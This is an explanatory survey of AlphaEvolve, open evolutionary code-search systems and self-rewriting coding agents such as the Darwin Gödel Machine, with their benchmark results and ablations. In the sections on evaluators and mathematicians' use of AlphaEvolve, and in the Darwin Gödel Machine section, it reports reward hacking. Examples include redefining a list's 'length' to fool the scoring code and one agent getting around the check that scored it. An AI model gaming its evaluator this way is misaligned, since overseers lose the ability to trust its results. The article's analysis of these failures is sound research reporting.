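The exponent is log₄ 49 ≈ 2.807 with *r* = 49 and log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792 with *r* = 48. For matrices with 4,096 rows, which take six levels, lowering *r* from 49 to 48 reduces the number of products by almost 12%, from 49⁶ (about 13.8 billion) to 48⁶ (about 12.2 billion). The ordinary method needs 68.7 billion. *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication* (2026) compares the 2.792 exponent with the exponent of about 2.805 for a recent 6×6 method. Theorists have had methods with exponents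 below 2.4 for decades, but these involve so much extra work that nobody uses them.

The original 48-product method used complex coefficients. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three multiplications of real numbers, so the method saved nothing for real matrices. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) eliminated the complex coefficients in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. For invertible matrices *U*, *V* and *W*, replacing *A* by *U*⁻¹*AV* and *B* by *V*⁻¹*BW* turns the product *AB* into *U*⁻¹*ABW*, from which one can recover *AB*. This changes the method's coefficients but not its number of products. They found a choice of *U*, *V* and *W* that made all the coefficients fractions, so the method now works in any arithmetic where one can divide by two.

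They also note that someone else had announced a similar 48-product result earlier, which complicates Novikov and colleagues' claim that AlphaEvolve was first. In a follow-up, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) add that the earlier method requires complex numbers, and they give a variant of AlphaEvolve's method with smaller rounding errors.

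Additions count too. The first version with fractions needed 315 additions, subtractions and scalings besides its 48 products. By October 2026, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, had cut this to 204, but the best 49-product version needs only 156. Repeated all the way down, the two methods cost roughly

7.375 *n*^2.7925 and 5.727 *n*^2.8074

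operations. From these figures, the 48-product method becomes cheaper only for matrices with more than about 24 million rows. Dumas and colleagues also describe versions that first convert the matrices to another form, which lowers the constants to about 5.667 and 5. Leaving out the cost of the conversion, that would bring the break-even point down to a few thousand rows. So far the result matters more as evidence of what the search can find than as a way to save computing time.

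Nobody knows whether 47 products are enough in ordinary arithmetic. Agarwal (2026), in *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition*, proved that any shorter method must differ from one particular 48-term version in at least 13 terms. A search that changes fewer than 13 terms of that version therefore cannot find a shorter method, but the proof does not exclude one that differs more.

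### Tests on open mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in analysis, combinatorics, number theory and geometry. They started each search from a simple or random object. In about 75% of cases AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction, and in about 20% it found a better one.

Many of the improvements are small. In Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question about splitting a set of whole numbers into two halves, AlphaEvolve lowered the best upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. These are still new results on problems that specialists had worked on. Matching a known result is weaker evidence, because a model may have read about the construction during training. The percentages also don't estimate AlphaEvolve's success on mathematics in general, since the list of problems was curated. Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano, two mathematicians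 outside the company, suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve set records and advised on how to formulate them.

Both joined two Google DeepMind researchers for the larger study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which covers 67 problems and includes failures. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several, but fell short of it in others. According to the study, AlphaEvolve works best when the score rises smoothly as a candidate improves, and sometimes struggles otherwise. The study also found that it was good at finding results that were within reach of existing ideas but that nobody had taken the time to look for, and that it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. Experts using older methods could probably have matched some of the improvements, but AlphaEvolve could be applied to many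 problems because preparing each one took at most a few hours on average.

The study also tried a harder kind of task, in which AlphaEvolve had to write one program that gives a good construction for every size of a problem. One example was the finite field Kakeya problem. Take a prime number *p* and a three-dimensional grid of *p*³ points, in which arithmetic wraps around at *p*. A Kakeya set contains a full line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. The evaluator tried each program on many large primes and averaged the results, which favored general constructions over tricks that work for one prime. For primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found sets with

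¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛

points. For *p* = 13 that is 697 of the 2,197 points. The first two terms match the best earlier bound, so the improvement is only in the small remainder.

A score on many primes doesn't prove that a construction works for all of them, so the researchers used other AI systems to find and check a proof. Deep Think, a Gemini-based reasoning system, derived the formula and a proof, and AlphaProof translated the proof into a form that the proof-checking program Lean could verify. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. The four-dimensional construction turned out to be close to one in an existing paper that nobody had given AlphaEvolve.

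### The work people do

A hint improved AlphaEvolve's results on a related problem, finding small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is like a Kakeya set, but every point in the grid must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In two dimensions, where the side *q* of the grid is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew of sets of about *q*² − *q*^1.5 points. Without help, AlphaEvolve found only sets that left out roughly *q* log *q* points, far fewer than *q*^1.5 when *q* is large. When the researchers reran the experiment and told it that the smaller size was possible, without explaining how, AlphaEvolve quickly came close to that size and eventually reached it with several different constructions.

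In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced a promising but complicated construction. The mathematicians simplified it by hand, added ideas from probability, and obtained a better bound than either AlphaEvolve's or the previous record. Tao wrote a separate paper about the result.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert in the problem. People also had to choose a suitable score. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders led to faster and better results than the obvious score, the number of touching cylinders. The distance-based score rewards partial progress, whereas most small changes leave the number of touching cylinders the same.

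Users also have to prevent reward hacking. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks it only at a list of points, the search can find a function that is positive at those points and negative between them. The study describes several such loopholes and says that designing an evaluator without them is critical.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at this work by following eleven mathematicians outside Google who used AlphaEvolve for three months. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments and later published several papers on what they found. They usually ran more than one experiment on a problem. One participant started with a series of short runs, correcting the setup each time, before trying any that lasted several days. Another wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few flat slices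 as possible, but AlphaEvolve made no progress because the score changed only when a whole slice became unnecessary. The participant and a member of the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving credit for slices that cut almost all the edges.

Reward hacking was frequent, even though AlphaEvolve could not edit the evaluation function and another AI system checked each setup for known loopholes. In one case, AlphaEvolve created a new kind of list and redefined its "length", so code measuring the list got a false answer. A participant recalled that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Bäuerle and colleagues work at Google DeepMind and designed the interface they were studying, so their praise for it should be discounted somewhat, but they had little reason to exaggerate the cheating.

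These studies make it hard to say how much of a discovery to credit to AlphaEvolve. It runs for days without help, but only after people have chosen the problem, designed the scoring and closed its loopholes. When an expert gives it a hint, it may be completing an idea the expert had already partly worked out. But the hint in the Nikodym experiment contained no method, so AlphaEvolve had to find one itself.

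### Results reported in 2026

In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues on the AlphaEvolve team summarised a year of further results. AlphaEvolve had helped Tao and others solve some of the problems left by Paul Erdős, and had improved lower bounds on Ramsey numbers. A Ramsey number is the smallest size at which any network must contain one of two given patterns, so finding a larger network with neither pattern raises the lower bound. AlphaEvolve is well suited to this search because a single such network proves the new bound, and a program can check it. The team also reported a better lower bound for the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places.

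The scientific results are mostly improvements to software that scientists use:

- In genetics, AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a program that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, and errors in detecting genetic variants fell by 30%.
- On a problem of planning the flow of power through an electricity grid, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable plan from 14% to over 88%.
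- In quantum physics, it proposed circuits for simulating molecules on Google's Willow quantum processor, with a tenth of the error of earlier optimised circuits.
- For natural disasters such as floods and wildfires, it raised the overall accuracy of risk predictions by 5% across 20 categories.

These figures come from a company's summary of its successes, so they don't show how often AlphaEvolve failed or whether another method would have done as well. The power grid result is the most striking, but a starting rate of 14% may have left a lot of room for improvement. The results do show that the approach can be applied to practical problems in several fields, including Google's own data centres, chips and model training.

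### Which parts of the search matter

Novikov and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to find out what each contributes. They tested the versions on the matrix problem and the kissing number problem, and averaged three runs of each.

| Version | What changed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | The model received the same starting program every time | Both problems |
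| No context | The prompt contained no background on the problem | Both problems |
| Small model only | One small model replaced the mixture | Matrices |
| No prompt evolution | The model's own instructions were left out | Matrices |
| No full-file evolution | Only the function that measures error could change | Matrices |

The full system did better than every reduced version, and Novikov and colleagues conclude that each part contributes significantly. The version without evolution did worse, which shows that building on earlier programs helps. This doesn't show that MAP-Elites or islands are necessary, because a simpler search that always edits the best program so far would also build on earlier programs. Open-source imitations such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve have since made it easier for outsiders to test such alternatives.

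The prompt evolution result is the most relevant to self-improvement, because the instructions in its prompts are the only part of itself that AlphaEvolve changes. When it was allowed to change them, it found better matrix methods with the same amount of computing. This is self-improvement by the definitions used here, but only on one problem. The experiment does not show whether the evolved instructions would help with a different problem, or help AlphaEvolve write even better instructions.

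Stronger models help, but not always enough to justify their price. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* compared two models on a problem about how evenly a function can overlap with a shifted copy of itself. The stronger model cost about 15 times as much for text it read and 30 times as much for text it wrote. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still cost less overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. But the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions for Nikodym sets. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheaper one, perhaps because the cheaper model's suggestions were more varied.

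### The need for an automatic evaluator

AlphaEvolve's main limitation, according to Novikov and colleagues, is that it needs an automatic evaluator. Searching through thousands of candidates would be impractical if each required a manual laboratory experiment. A simulation can sometimes replace the experiment, but the search then favours programs that score well in the simulation, even where the simulation is wrong. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model's judgement as a score, although its developers have not optimised it for that.

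Even in mathematics, an evaluator can check only part of what people want to know. The arrangement of 593 spheres proves that at least 593 fit, but it doesn't show whether 594 would. A search that fails to fit 594 doesn't prove it impossible either, because that would take an argument covering all possible arrangements, and the evaluator only scores individual ones.

Running AlphaEvolve doesn't change the Gemini models it uses. Novikov and colleagues propose training future Gemini models to produce directly the results that current models reach only with AlphaEvolve's search. They expect this would probably improve the next version of AlphaEvolve too.

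## What independent analyses of evolutionary program search show

A run's best score doesn't show whether the gain came from a new algorithm, better constants in an old one, or overfitting to the evaluator's test cases. To tell these apart, researchers have to examine every program the search produced, along with its parent and its score. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so outsiders mostly study open systems that run the same basic loop.

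In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined four such agents. OpenEvolve is an open-source reproduction of AlphaEvolve with a similar archive. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve tries to use few evaluations, partly by rejecting programs that are too similar to earlier ones. In GEPA, a language model writes down lessons from past attempts to guide later edits. EvoX adapts its own search strategy during a run, so it modifies part of the improver as well as the programs.

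The EvoTrace dataset contains the full records of 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using five language models. The 16 tasks are six mathematical problems and ten optimisation problems from the programming contest site AtCoder. Its companion software, EvoReplay, restores a chosen point in a recorded run so that researchers can repeat it with one thing changed.

### What the edits changed

Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits into nine types:

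| Type of edit | What it does |
|---|---|
| Tuning | Changes constants, such as a step size, but not the method |
| Local refinement | Adjusts one routine without changing its role |
| Architectural change | Replaces a core part of the algorithm with a different approach |
| Composition | Adds a new component alongside the existing ones |
| Efficiency | Computes the same result faster |
| Bug fix | Corrects an error |
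| Pruning | Removes a component |
| Refactor | Reorganises the code without changing what it does |
| External dependency | Adds or removes an outside software library |

A language model labelled every edit and gave most of them more than one label. As a check, one of the researchers labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers, and their labels matched the model's exactly on 74.5% of them.

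Tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. Architectural changes had an odds ratio of 1.55 and efficiency changes 1.61. If 20% of other edits raised the score, an odds ratio of 1.55 would mean that about 28% of architectural changes did. External dependencies had the highest ratio, 3.58, but only 104 edits had this label, and it was the only label for which the model's classifications agreed poorly with the human's.

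Tuning can still be useful. Tuning edits were also overrepresented among those that set a new best score for the run, perhaps because the search tends to tune programs that are already good. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, likewise found that small steps can be a good strategy. They ran 15 older language models through the same simple evolutionary loop on eight tasks. The successful models made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of the possible solutions, while the novelty of a model's proposals did not predict its final result. The link between frequent improvements and success is not very surprising, since a run that keeps improving will usually end with a good score.

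The search also repeated itself. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code that edits added had been deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five iterations before. In one run, the search deleted a line that set a constant to 0.99992, restored it four iterations later, then deleted and restored it again. The share of restored lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Some of that rise is expected, because the number of deleted lines that a new line can match keeps growing.

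The 30% figure probably overstates the repetition. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones, but their appendix indicates that the figure also includes lines with different numbers and changes to comments. Restoring a line can also be the right way to undo a bad edit. Still, the records suggest that showing the model what earlier edits deleted would be an easy improvement.

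Most of the programs in a run did not lead to the winning program. The typical winning program was only six edits from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems.

### Repeating a breakthrough and tuning its constants

To find out how much of a breakthrough was luck, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs that had set a new best score and gave a model the original prompt for each one ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran, but they almost never matched the original program. In the median case, they scored 76% as high. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible from the same prompt. That conclusion seems too strong, because the prompt already contained a parent program with its own score. If the parent scored 90% as high as the breakthrough, a new program that scores 76% as high is worse than the parent.

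In a separate test, the researchers examined how much of a run's progress could have come from ordinary tuning. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a language model pick out the constants worth adjusting, typically six per program. They then tuned only those constants with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that tries some settings, fits a statistical model of how the score depends on them, and uses that model to choose what to try next. Each program got 24 trials, the first eight with random settings.

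Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. Pelleriti and colleagues also compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program of the whole run, and 13 did at least as well. The largest gain was on a problem about placing points so that no three form a very small triangle. The evolutionary run ended with a score of 0.521, while tuning a program from the middle of that run gave 0.886.

On these mathematical tasks, a conventional optimiser that uses little compute could have replaced much of the search in later iterations. It could not have replaced the earlier iterations, because it needed a well-structured program to start from. It would be sensible to have the language model propose program structures and an optimiser tune their numerical values.

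### Public scores and hidden scores

A kissing arrangement is valid however the search found it, but a contest program has to work on test cases that were not used in the search. AtCoder gives contestants public test cases and ranks their programs on private ones. A search that keeps whatever scores best on the public cases may overfit, meaning that it keeps programs that suit those cases but do worse on others. Overfitting can happen without deliberate exploitation of the evaluator.

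Pelleriti and colleagues took the best programs from 30 combinations of framework and problem and rescored them on the private cases. In nine combinations, the private score fell although the public score had risen. They report that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but their breakdown by framework shows three above that level: EvoX on three of eight problems, OpenEvolve on three of nine and ShinkaEvolve on two of six. These counts are too small to rank the frameworks.

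On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 AtCoder rating points on the private cases, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 despite a better public score. On another, three of the four frameworks overfitted. The problem predicted overfitting better than the framework did. EvoX did not improve both its public and private scores on any of its eight problems, so these results give no sign that adapting its own search strategy helped. But nobody ran EvoX without that feature, so the results are not a proper test of it.

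### Simple methods that do as well

AlphaEvolve's own ablations did not show whether a search needs an elaborate archive or only some way to build on earlier programs. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this with two very simple methods in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*.

In independent sampling, a language model answers the same prompt up to 2,000 times, and the best program is kept. In sequential sampling, the model first writes a batch of 20 programs. For each program in the next batch, the prompt includes three programs and their scores, chosen at random from those in the last batch that ran without errors. After ten batches, the process starts over from scratch. Sequential sampling has no islands or MAP-Elites grid, and it doesn't favor high-scoring programs as parents.

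Gideoni and colleagues compared sequential sampling and independent sampling with ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models, the same prompts and $20 per problem. Sequential sampling did better than ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and did worse on three. Independent sampling did better on two, tied on two and did worse on five. Some of the results are below, with AlphaEvolve's for reference. Higher is better in every row.

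| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Smallest triangle formed by 11 points | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |

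The researchers had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so another run might have changed some of these results. But they had no obvious reason to favor the simple methods, since Risi works at Sakana AI, which makes ShinkaEvolve, and Gideoni did part of the work as an intern there.

Sequential sampling also beat AIDE, a system built for machine learning competitions, in six of ten competitions. Each simple method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten AtCoder problems, although this comparison used public test cases.

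How people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. In one problem, the goal is to find a function that makes a certain bound as low as possible. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, searching among functions with only a few adjustable coefficients. When Gideoni and colleagues allowed more coefficients and rescaled the formula to avoid numerical errors, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3482.

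Prompts also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing circles contains expert hints. The system found the best known packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The same hints made both simple methods slightly worse, possibly because ShinkaEvolve's developers had written them to correct that system's typical mistakes. When each system uses its own prompt, a comparison may therefore reflect differences between the prompts rather than the systems.

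People usually write the problem formulation, the hints and the evaluator, and the search leaves them fixed, which matters for claims about self-improvement. Gideoni and colleagues argue that these systems are open-ended only in a limited sense, because they can't change the parts of the problem that matter most.

### Choosing agents by noisy scores

Gideoni and colleagues also examined searches for scaffolds, where the evaluator is much less reliable. The search wrote scaffolds that called a small language model up to ten times to answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. It tested each scaffold three times on the 30 questions from 2024 and kept the best-scoring scaffold.

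On the 2025 questions, the accuracy of the chosen scaffolds fell by more than ten percentage points. The newer questions may have been harder, but the accuracy of two hand-written scaffolds fell by only about five points. Those two sampled the model's answer to each question five or ten times and took the most common one, and they scored higher than every scaffold the searches had found. The chosen scaffolds also scored lower in ten more tests on the 2024 questions than they had during selection, so part of their apparent advantage was luck.

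Gideoni and colleagues got a better scaffold when they retested the most promising ones from independent sampling before choosing. It did about as well as the hand-written scaffold with ten answers. Retesting only the top fifth would cost about half as much as testing every scaffold equally thoroughly. A coding agent that rewrites itself and keeps the versions with the best benchmark scores faces the same problem.

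### Evidence that the machinery helps

In *CodeEvolve*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) found more support for elaborate searches. Their open-source framework of the same name combines islands, a MAP-Elites archive and prompts that a language model rewrites. They compared it with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems, running each framework three times per problem with the same budgets and the same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. CodeEvolve found the best solution on six problems, OpenEvolve on two and ShinkaEvolve on one.

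They also removed parts of CodeEvolve. On the problem of packing 32 circles into a square, the full version beat AlphaEvolve's published result, but a basic evolutionary search without CodeEvolve's methods did not. CodeEvolve still beat AlphaEvolve's result when its prompts left out a program's ancestors, as long as they included two or three other programs for inspiration. It fell short with a simpler archive in place of MAP-Elites, when the islands never exchanged programs, and when every island exchanged programs with every other. The successful version linked each island only to its two neighbors.

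These results are the most direct evidence that islands and MAP-Elites are useful, but the margins are tiny. AlphaEvolve's total radius was 2.93794 and CodeEvolve's best was 2.93957, a difference of less than 0.1%, though in mathematics a very small improvement can still be a new record. The ablations used three runs per version, and developers usually know how to get the best results from their own system.

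### Why the findings can both be right

Building on earlier programs tended to help in both AlphaEvolve's ablations and the simple-baseline study. Sequential sampling beat independent sampling on four of the nine problems, lost on two and tied on three. In the simple-baseline study, with a $20 budget, a crude way of reusing programs often worked as well as a sophisticated one.

The tasks also differed. Gideoni and colleagues did not try matrix multiplication, where AlphaEvolve's winning program took 15 rounds of edits. Their sequential method restarted after ten batches, so it had less opportunity to accumulate changes. The kissing number was the only problem in both studies, and no method on a $20 budget came near the 592 spheres known before AlphaEvolve, so the simple methods' lead over ShinkaEvolve on that problem doesn't show what it takes to set a record.

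Computing budgets are hard to compare. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing on one evaluation, whereas Gideoni and colleagues stopped each program after five minutes. They expect their conclusions to hold for larger budgets, and cite work by George Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple search was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each. Even one system's efficiency depends on whether time or computing is scarce. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that running more searches in parallel made AlphaEvolve find good constructions sooner but used more computing overall.

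The language model may matter as well. With Gemini 2.5, ShinkaEvolve packed 26 circles whose radii summed to 2.63598. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, its best of three runs reached only 2.61551 in tests by Assumpção and colleagues, though other settings also differed. Elaborate search methods may help a weaker model more, because a stronger one can find a good program with less guidance.

### Searching among ideas

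One remedy for searches that spend too much effort on details is to supply better ideas. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran an OpenEvolve-style search on a program that predicts the properties of molecules. Over 100 iterations the score rose only from 0.791 to 0.797, and the best program came from a single edit to the starting one. Their own system, which searches the scientific literature before each edit, reached 0.815. This is a modest gain on one task, but it suggests that the original search stopped producing useful ideas before its 100 iterations were over.

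In *ExpEvolve*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead extract ideas from the programs a search has already tried. A language model compares programs with very different scores and proposes features that might explain the gap, such as a particular optimisation technique. The system keeps a feature if it helps predict which programs score higher, and requests new programs with or without it. The researchers also prove that if two features always occur together in the programs tried, it is impossible to tell from the scores which one matters. This is a reason to keep some variety in a search even when one design is clearly ahead.

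ExpEvolve builds on sequential sampling and uses it for part of every batch. On 11 mathematical tasks with a budget of 200 programs, it beat both plain sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve in most settings, in the best case with a fifth of the evaluations.

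## Experiments with coding agents that rewrite their own code

The searches described so far mostly improve programs for outside tasks, but the same kind of loop can work on the code of the agent that writes the edits. Two early designs did this. Zelikman and colleagues' Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP, 2024) scores each new version of itself by the quality of the programs that version produces. Robeyns and colleagues' Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025) is a complete coding agent that edits its own Python code. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the agent's version with the best benchmark results directs the next edit, and sub-agents propose, write and check the change.

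### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues start the Darwin Gödel Machine with one deliberately simple agent, which consists of a frozen language model, a short prompt and two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views, creates or completely overwrites files.

At the start of a round, a fixed program draws a parent at random from the archive. The odds favor agents that score well and have few working children. If agent *i* solves a share *α*ᵢ of its test tasks and has *n*ᵢ children that can still edit code, its weight is

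*w*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*α*ᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*ᵢ)

and its chance of becoming the parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor rises steeply for scores around 50%. The second falls to a half after one working child and to a third after two.

Suppose the archive holds two agents. Agent A solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Agent B solves 30% and has no children, so its weight is 0.119 × 1 = 0.119. B therefore has a 54% chance of being chosen as the parent. Before A had any children, its weight was 0.5 and its chance of being chosen was 81%.

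Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, analyses the parent's test logs to find something to change. Zhang and colleagues explain in their appendix that they used o1 for this in the experiments because it reasoned better than the other models available, though their main text describes the parent as analysing its own logs. o1 receives the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the parent's attempted solution, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. It must propose one improvement that would help on any project, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent then carries out the request on its own code, inside a sandbox.

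Showing o1 the hidden tests creates a risk that it will propose changes that help only with those tests. Zhang and colleagues read through the logs and the modified agents and found no sign of this, though in a separate experiment one agent got around the check that scored it.

Finally, the system tests the child on ten tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On the harder of the two benchmarks, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140, for a total of 200. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, however low its score.

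### Results after 80 rounds

Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real open-source Python projects, each asking for a code change that resolves a reported issue. Polyglot has 225 smaller tasks in languages such as C++, Rust and Python, most of which involve writing a single file. On the SWE-bench Verified test subset, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best agent solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the share solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

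During the Polyglot search, which used only a small subset of the benchmark, the best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The gain on the full benchmark was smaller, as one would expect when a search keeps the agents that do best on a few dozen tasks.

The agent changed its editing tool so it could show selected lines and replace a single passage, instead of rewriting a whole file to change one line. It also added the ability to attempt a task several times, take earlier attempts into account, and have a language model pick the best result. People who design coding agents had used similar features before, but here the system found and combined them without a person choosing each one. Some of the gain came from spending more on each task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents generally cost more to run, although some expensive agents did badly.

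Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created in rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that always continued from the highest-scoring agent would have discarded both.

One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Most of the money went to testing, since running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost around $350. Running one on 60 Polyglot tasks with a cheaper model cost $5.

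The 50% score, from 2025, matched that of the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. By September 1, 2026, the top score had reached 97.0%, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved it in a minimal scaffold with a command line as its only tool. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

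Scores that high are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that scores 97% must therefore pass most of the faulty tests, perhaps partly because it was trained on the published fixes.

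### Removing parts of the system

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions for comparison.

| Version | How it works | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | No changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | Modified agents modify themselves | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed modifier | The starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best parent only | The top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
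| No archive | Each working child replaces its parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Keeping the modifier fixed tests how much self-reference contributes, because an agent that gets better at coding can't use that skill on its own code. This version still gained 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench. Nearly two thirds of the improvement therefore needed only a search over scaffolds, with the same unimproved agent writing all the edits.

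The remaining 11 points are evidence that self-reference helps. More direct evidence is that 51.3% of the agents the full system produced on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5% with the fixed modifier. Modified agents seem to have broken their successors less often.

However, each version ran for the same number of rounds, at a cost of about $22,000 for the full system and $10,000 for the fixed modifier. It is therefore unclear how well the fixed modifier would have done with twice as many rounds. Zhang and colleagues say its gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that extra rounds would not have closed the whole gap. They repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report no standard deviation for the reduced versions.

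The version without an archive did worst, but it also replaced each agent with its child even when the child scored lower, so one bad edit damaged every later agent. A system without an archive could still reject edits that lower its score. The version that always chose the top scorer is therefore a fairer test of the idea that mediocre agents are worth keeping. It finished about 10 points behind the full system on SWE-bench and 8 behind on Polyglot.

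### Using the evolved agents elsewhere

If an evolved agent has only adapted to one model or set of tasks, its advantage should disappear when either changes. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the model in their best SWE-bench agent, which had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the evolved agent scored 33.0% and the starting agent 23.0%. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 59.5% and 19.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting agent, but much better in the evolved one.

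The same agent scored almost as high on Polyglot (28.9%) as the agent evolved on that benchmark, although it had never been tested on Polyglot during the search. The best Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a small improvement over the starting agent's 20.0%. A search on Polyglot's Python tasks alone also produced an agent that did well in other programming languages.

The Polyglot agent, which evolved with o3-mini solving the test tasks, showed much smaller gains over the starting agent with other models. It scored 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with the starting agent's 32.0%, and 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but each difference is about three tasks out of 225.

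In the Polyglot run, o3-mini attempted the tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits to the agent's code. The argument for recursive self-improvement is that an agent that solves coding tasks better will also edit itself better. But the evolved scaffold hardly helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve Polyglot tasks, so there is little reason to think it made Claude 3.5 Sonnet a better editor. The fixed modifier still did worse on Polyglot, so either the evolved scaffold helped with editing in ways the Polyglot tasks don't measure, or part of that gap was luck.

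### Judging an agent by its descendants

The rule for choosing parents is based on the assumption that high-scoring agents will have good descendants. Wang and colleagues checked this in search trees from finished runs by comparing the score the Darwin Gödel Machine would use for each agent with the best score among its descendants. The correlation was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. An agent may score well because of a change that leaves little room for further progress, while a weaker one may have a flexible design that later edits can build on.

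Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead judges an agent by its clade, a term that biologists use for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The estimate for agent *a* is

tasks solved by all agents in the clade of *a* / tasks attempted by all agents in the clade of *a*

For example, suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 20 and 19. The clade's success rate is 69 out of 180, or 38%. Agent B solves only 24 of 60, but its children solve 30 and 33, so its clade's rate is 87 out of 180, or 48%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore ranks B above A, whereas a search that uses individual scores does the opposite.

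The clade estimate had correlations of 0.778 and 0.626 with the best descendant's score. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing that descendant so that the estimate would not include the score it was meant to predict. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results, and without the weighting, the advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller, 0.512 against 0.406. Results from an agent's other descendants also naturally help to predict the best one's score, but a new agent has no descendants to supply such results.

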